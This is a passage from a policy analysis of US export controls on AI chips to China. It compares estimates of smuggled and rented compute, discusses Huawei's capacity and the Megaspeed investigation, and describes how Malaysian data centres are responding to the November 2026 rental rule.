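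Nvidia's other objection is about trust. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that Nvidia chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers could use them too. A timing check requires neither, since it reveals to the server only which chip answered and how quickly. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says the checks would protect customers' privacy. It adds that BIS could approve more exports if it knew where the chips went, which would help Nvidia.

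Nvidia still has some reason to worry about later legislation. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect. That would be close to a kill switch, since the chip wouldn't work without permission.

The biggest limit on location verification is that it shows where a chip is, not who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. If a Chinese firm rents 1,000 H100s there, every chip will pass a location check. Location verification therefore helps against smuggling but not rental, and if it worked well, it would probably push some smugglers' customers into renting.

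Hardware might eventually reveal more. Fist and colleagues note that AI chips can already report securely on some properties of the code they run. They propose a consortium to develop this technology, mainly so that rival countries could verify agreements about AI. They say that none of it is mature and that barely 50 people worldwide work on it.

### Nvidia's argument that controls have backfired

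Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that smuggling is only one reason. Nvidia's leaders have gone further, arguing that the controls help China.

At Computex in Taipei in May 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls "a failure". He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and that the controls had given Chinese rivals the energy and government support to develop faster. He also said that month that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, noting that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. By October, he put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero.

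These claims don't fit together well. If nobody was diverting chips and Nvidia's legal sales had fallen to nothing, then the controls were keeping Nvidia's chips out of China, as intended. In fact, prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes. The lost sales hurt Nvidia, but they count as a policy failure only if Chinese chips replaced the missing ones. The argument therefore depends on whether Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, could fill the gap.

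Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith said Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, and cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

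Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, report that the Trump administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. They also report that Chinese companies have ordered more than 2 million H200s, each with about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C. The comparison, assuming all of Huawei's output was 910Cs, is:

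2,000,000 H200s × 1.32 ≈ 2.6 million 910Cs

That is more than three years of Huawei's output by the higher estimate and thirteen by the lower. If those orders went through, China would gain far more compute in the near term than Huawei could lose from the competition.

The strongest evidence for Nvidia's position is a Chinese model released in June 2026. According to *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the model may match Anthropic's Mythos, a leading US model, on cybersecurity, and its developer reportedly trained it on Chinese chips. That is plausible even if Feith's figures are right. A 60-day training run of 10^26 operations needs 48,000 H100s, which equal about 63,000 910Cs by rated performance. Huawei's less mature software would raise that number, but 63,000 is under a third of even the lower estimate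 for 2025. A chip shortage therefore limits how many very capable models China can train and how many people can use them, but it doesn't stop China from training a few.

Nvidia also shares the hope behind the H20 sales, that supplying China keeps it dependent on American technology. The January 2026 decision to consider H200 sales tested this, and the early results were poor for Nvidia. Tan reports that Beijing's response was lukewarm. It was pressing Chinese technology companies to adopt domestic chips and reportedly considering its own limits on imports. Chinese companies had ordered many H200s, so the reluctance seems to have come mainly from the government. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise found that permitting the sales did not appear to be changing China's push for its own chips. Nvidia could reply that years of controls had already convinced Beijing not to rely on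 American suppliers. That may be true, but then lifting the controls now couldn't undo the damage.

### Retaliation, leverage and Chinese suppliers

Tan's objections apply to cloud controls as well as chip controls. One is that China can retaliate. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by Chinese companies, and China responded with sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for weapons and many other products. China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing. US tariffs had also provoked Beijing. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year.

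Supporters of controls can cite the same episode as evidence that controls give the United States something to trade, because it secured continued access to rare earths partly by suspending its new rules. But it gave up the new restriction to regain supplies it had before, which is a poor bargain. The older chip controls survived, so the risk of retaliation is mainly an argument against expanding controls. The November 2026 rule is an expansion, though case-by-case licensing allows the government to soften it without repealing it.

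Tan also describes cloud controls as leverage that the United States can use only once. Cutting off rented compute would hurt most in a crisis, after China had come to depend on it. Doing it early gives Chinese companies time to adapt and Beijing another reason to build its own chips. The best reply is that this leverage is shrinking anyway as Beijing moves companies to domestic hardware. Chinese developers also keep the models they train while the United States waits. Tan adds that closing off rental would make chip licences more valuable in negotiations, because a company that can rent the best chips has less need to buy slightly older ones.

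Tan's last objection is that customers in Southeast Asia may turn to Chinese suppliers. Checking tenants costs money and drives some away, so a Malaysian data centre might prefer Huawei chips that come without American conditions. The region matters commercially, as Tan expects its market for co-location, in which data centres rent out space and power for other companies' servers, to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. Countries that stop using American chips might also drop American technical standards.

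For now, Chinese suppliers have few chips to export. AI Frontiers reported in December 2025 that Huawei wasn't exporting AI chips and was unlikely to start before it had met demand at home. Its production depended on high-bandwidth memory, which is also under US export control. Even if Huawei sold chips to Malaysia, China wouldn't gain any compute by renting them back, since it could have used the same chips at home. Losing the Malaysian market would hurt American companies and American influence in the region but do little to help Chinese developers train models.

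Phillips-Robins and Tan propose a compromise between selling freely and refusing to sell. The United States would allow exports of chips about as good as China's own widely available ones, and cap the number so that total US compute stayed eight or nine times China's. They estimate that US compute is now 9 to 12 times China's. Representative John Moolenaar would stop sales whenever US compute fell below 10 times China's.

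Both versions need an estimate of Chinese compute. Phillips-Robins and Tan define a country's compute by its stock of chips, which leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppose the United States has 110 units of compute and China has 10, a ratio of 11 to 1. If Chinese companies also rent 2 units in Malaysia, the ratio of American compute to the compute they can use is about 9 to 1. Moolenaar's limit would already have stopped the sales if it counted the rented units.

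## How much compute reaches Chinese firms by smuggling and by rental

Chinese companies probably get more compute by renting chips abroad than from chips smuggled into China. Central estimates range from about 670,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents for rental and from about 450,000 to 660,000 for smuggling, but the margins of error are wide enough that smuggling could supply more. Researchers based these estimates on court documents, press reports and sales figures; nobody has counted the chips directly.

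### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling, with a central figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of the compute in China and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, most of China's compute would be smuggled.

Epoch estimated the same quantity in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, that the known cases were 25% of the total, gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

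The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers selling the chips inside China by the number of chips each sells in a year, a method Epoch took from Grunewald and Fist's 2025 work for CNAS. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. After adding chips for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, it arrived at a total of about 700,000.

The first method depends heavily on the detection rate. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and they make up 25% of all smuggling, the total is 600,000. At 10%, the total is 1.5 million, and at 80%, it is about 190,000. Epoch based its 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling.

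Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's list. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. They state in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the total did. Most of the allegations on Epoch's list remain unproven in court. The Hao Global case, which ended in a plea deal, involved only 1,776 chips.

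Epoch combined its two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which narrowed the range and raised the central figure. The separate estimates range from 180,000 to 1.6 million and from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Some cases also appear in the evidence for both methods. The wider, separate ranges seem to reflect the large uncertainty better.

Earlier estimates were lower but compatible. Grunewald and Fist put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the total through 2025 at about 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement only weakly supports any of the figures, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed its dealer model. New disclosures can also change all of the estimates. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents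 when the Supermicro case became public.

The growth in smuggling is clearer than the total amount. By Epoch's figures, the number of chips smuggled per year rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, and the compute they supplied tripled from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. Compute grew faster than the chip count because smugglers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, which is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. A US ban on H20 sales from April to July 2025 also raised demand for smuggled chips. Epoch thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may have reduced smuggling since then.

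Counts of smuggled chips may also overstate how useful the chips are to their owners. As ChinaTalk points out, Nvidia won't service a smuggled cluster that breaks down, and it isn't clear how well other engineers can repair one.

### Rented compute

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents from cloud providers. The upper bound is all the compute in the world that they could conceivably rent. King started with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services left 16 million, excluding compute set aside for leading US AI developers left 11 million, and sorting through the remaining buyers left about 9 million. Chinese companies could reach that figure only if they were the cloud industry's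 sole remaining customers, so it is almost no help in estimating how much they actually use.

The lower bound of 670,000 comes from reports of actual rentals. King thinks the true number is probably close to that, if the reports are accurate, because the upper bound of 9 million is far more than anything journalists have found. That is a good reason to reject the upper bound, but a weaker reason to settle on the lower one, since some rentals must have gone unreported.

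The lower bound may also overstate current use. King writes that China is renting "or will be renting" a large amount of compute in Malaysia, and some of the largest reported deals were still plans when journalists wrote about them. It's safer to treat 670,000 as a rough measure of reported deals than as the number of chips running for Chinese customers in May 2026.

ChinaTalk's estimate is about 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up the likely sizes of known clusters in Southeast Asia, the largest of which is in Johor, Malaysia, and involves the Chinese company ByteDance and the US cloud company Oracle. It estimated the size of data centres elsewhere from tender documents and other reports, then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is a guess, and ChinaTalk calls the whole figure "the mother of all uncertainties". It asked the four largest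 US cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

ChinaTalk added rented compute to smuggled, legally imported and Chinese-made chips to get a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, reached the same total by estimating demand. It estimated that China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for its AI services and training, then assumed that only 20% of the country's chips were in use at any moment. Assuming 10% would give a total of 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million. Because the share in use is so uncertain, the match between the two articles could easily be luck and does little to confirm the rental figure.

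The smuggling and rental figures also measure different things. Chinese owners can use smuggled chips until the chips wear out, while rented compute lasts only as long as the contract. If the firm in the earlier example smuggles in 1,000 H100s and runs them for four years, it gets about 35 million chip-hours. If it rents 1,000 H100s for three months, it gets about 2.2 million. Both could appear in these estimates as 1,000 H100-equivalents. The difference shrinks for rental contracts of five to seven years.

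Adding the two figures can also count the same chips twice. Suppose 1,000 chips disappear from one Malaysian data centre and turn up in another, where they run for a Chinese customer. A smuggling estimate might include them as presumed to be in China, while a rental estimate includes them in Malaysia. A fair comparison would use chip-hours over the same year, but only the providers and their customers have those records for rented chips.

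Rental has more room to grow. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite images, that one campus in Johor holds 584,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as King's lower bound for all Chinese rentals. Epoch lists the owner of the chips as unknown, and the estimate doesn't show how much of the campus, if any, serves Chinese customers.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use overseas compute for large-scale training because of network delays. Such delays are a problem for training split across many small rentals, but probably not for training on a single large cluster. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

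### Three rentals and the new threshold

Three reported deals give a better idea of what the November rule has to deal with. At 2.5 H100s per Blackwell chip, they compare with the rule's threshold of about 760 H100s as follows:

| Customer | Location | Chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwells | 5,750 | 8 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | 49 |
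| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s (planned) | 90,000 | 118 |

Tencent's December 2025 deal with a Japanese cloud provider was worth $1.2 billion. The ByteDance figure comes from March 2026 press reports of a plan with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider. KrASIA's *ByteDance eyes Malaysia AI cluster* describes about 500 Blackwell systems for ByteDance's global research and applications.

The ByteDance cluster was far from complete when the reports appeared. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) quotes Aolani as saying it was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware. At the planned cluster's price per chip, $100 million would buy about 1,400 B200s, or 4% of the planned total. That many would still be well above the threshold if they all served ByteDance.

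These rentals were generally legal at the time, and the Carnegie Endowment describes such arrangements as neither clandestine nor illicit. A rental could still have broken the law if the customer was on a sanctions list or used the chips for a prohibited purpose. BIS now takes a stricter view of some past rentals.

All three deals exceed the threshold. To stay below it, INF Tech would have to spread its chips over at least eight unconnected data centres, which would be inconvenient but seems possible. Tencent would need 50 and ByteDance 119. Companies with very large clusters are therefore more likely to apply for a licence, hide who they are or claim an exemption. ByteDance might claim an exemption, since it owns TikTok and the rule exempts the software that recommends videos.

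### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, shows how one intermediary could supply Chinese companies through both rental and smuggling. Renting them time on its chips was generally legal until November 2026, but US officials suspect Megaspeed of also sending them chips.

Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips to China partly because it reportedly imported more Nvidia chips than Nvidia found at its sites. According to press figures that Epoch quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents of alleged diversion, but its model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. The chips could also be in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't count.

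The reporting shows that Megaspeed is under investigation, but not that it broke the law. PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reports that outside lawyers are leading an internal investigation. Megaspeed says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business", according to The National's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left last year as it launches internal investigation* (2026).

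There is also some reason to want someone other than Nvidia to count the chips, since Nvidia's inventory is one of the two numbers on which the allegation depends.

If the missing chips are in China, location verification could have shown that they had moved, but customer checks would not have helped, because Megaspeed, the company responsible for the checks, would have been the smuggler. If the chips are in Malaysia and rented to Chinese customers, only Megaspeed's customer records would show who is using them.

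### Enforcement and the rule's first weeks

In the smuggling cases, someone often had a chance to notice. Prosecutors say the front company in the Supermicro case could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying, which a visit to its premises would probably have revealed. BIS put a hold on shipments to that company long before the indictment became public. In another case, a broker's order for a Chinese appliance maker was so large, at $120 million, that Nvidia inspected the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

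These cases suggest that BIS could catch more smuggling by visiting large buyers, although small dealers would be harder to find. BIS can't expect much help once the chips reach China, because selling them there is legal.

Enforcing the limits on rental depends even more on other governments, because the chips stay in data centres abroad, often owned by foreign companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. An inspector who asked only who owned the building or who operated the chips would not learn that Alibaba was using them.

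Malaysia has so far said that it will cooperate. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or tranship advanced US AI chips, which helps against smuggling but doesn't affect a tenant who uses the chips in Malaysia. The government said on 18 November 2026 that data centres had to follow the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A few days later it was preparing an advisory for operators.

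Malaysia has mixed incentives to comply with US chip export controls. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud services made up nearly 44% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026. The country needs American chips, which gives it a strong reason to comply, but strict checks would drive away Chinese tenants who pay for much of the construction. The US government has tried to strengthen the incentive to comply, and Stan notes that its possible penalties for tolerating evasion include additions to the Entity List.

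The rule's first reported effects have been on finance. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes investors and lenders reassessing the risks of projects in Johor that depend on Chinese demand. A provider that loses its Chinese tenant may struggle to repay its loans, because a single contract like Tencent's can cover the cost of the equipment. Tencent's contract comes to $80,000 per chip, while the hardware for ByteDance's cluster would cost about $69,000 per chip.

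Garcia Herrero (2026) argues in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia and that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. The threshold probably does cover a data centre with even one substantial Chinese AI company as a tenant, but not one without customers from China or the other listed countries.

A separate US policy makes the early effects harder to interpret. In November President Trump also announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centres overseas. Xinhua cites an estimate by Kenanga Research, a Malaysian research firm, that the plan could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity. If a project in Johor stalls this winter, the cause may be the loss of a Chinese tenant, an American investor or both.

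The amount of compute that Chinese companies rent may not have fallen much yet. The grace period for existing operators runs until 17 February 2027, and the effect after that will depend on how many licences BIS grants.
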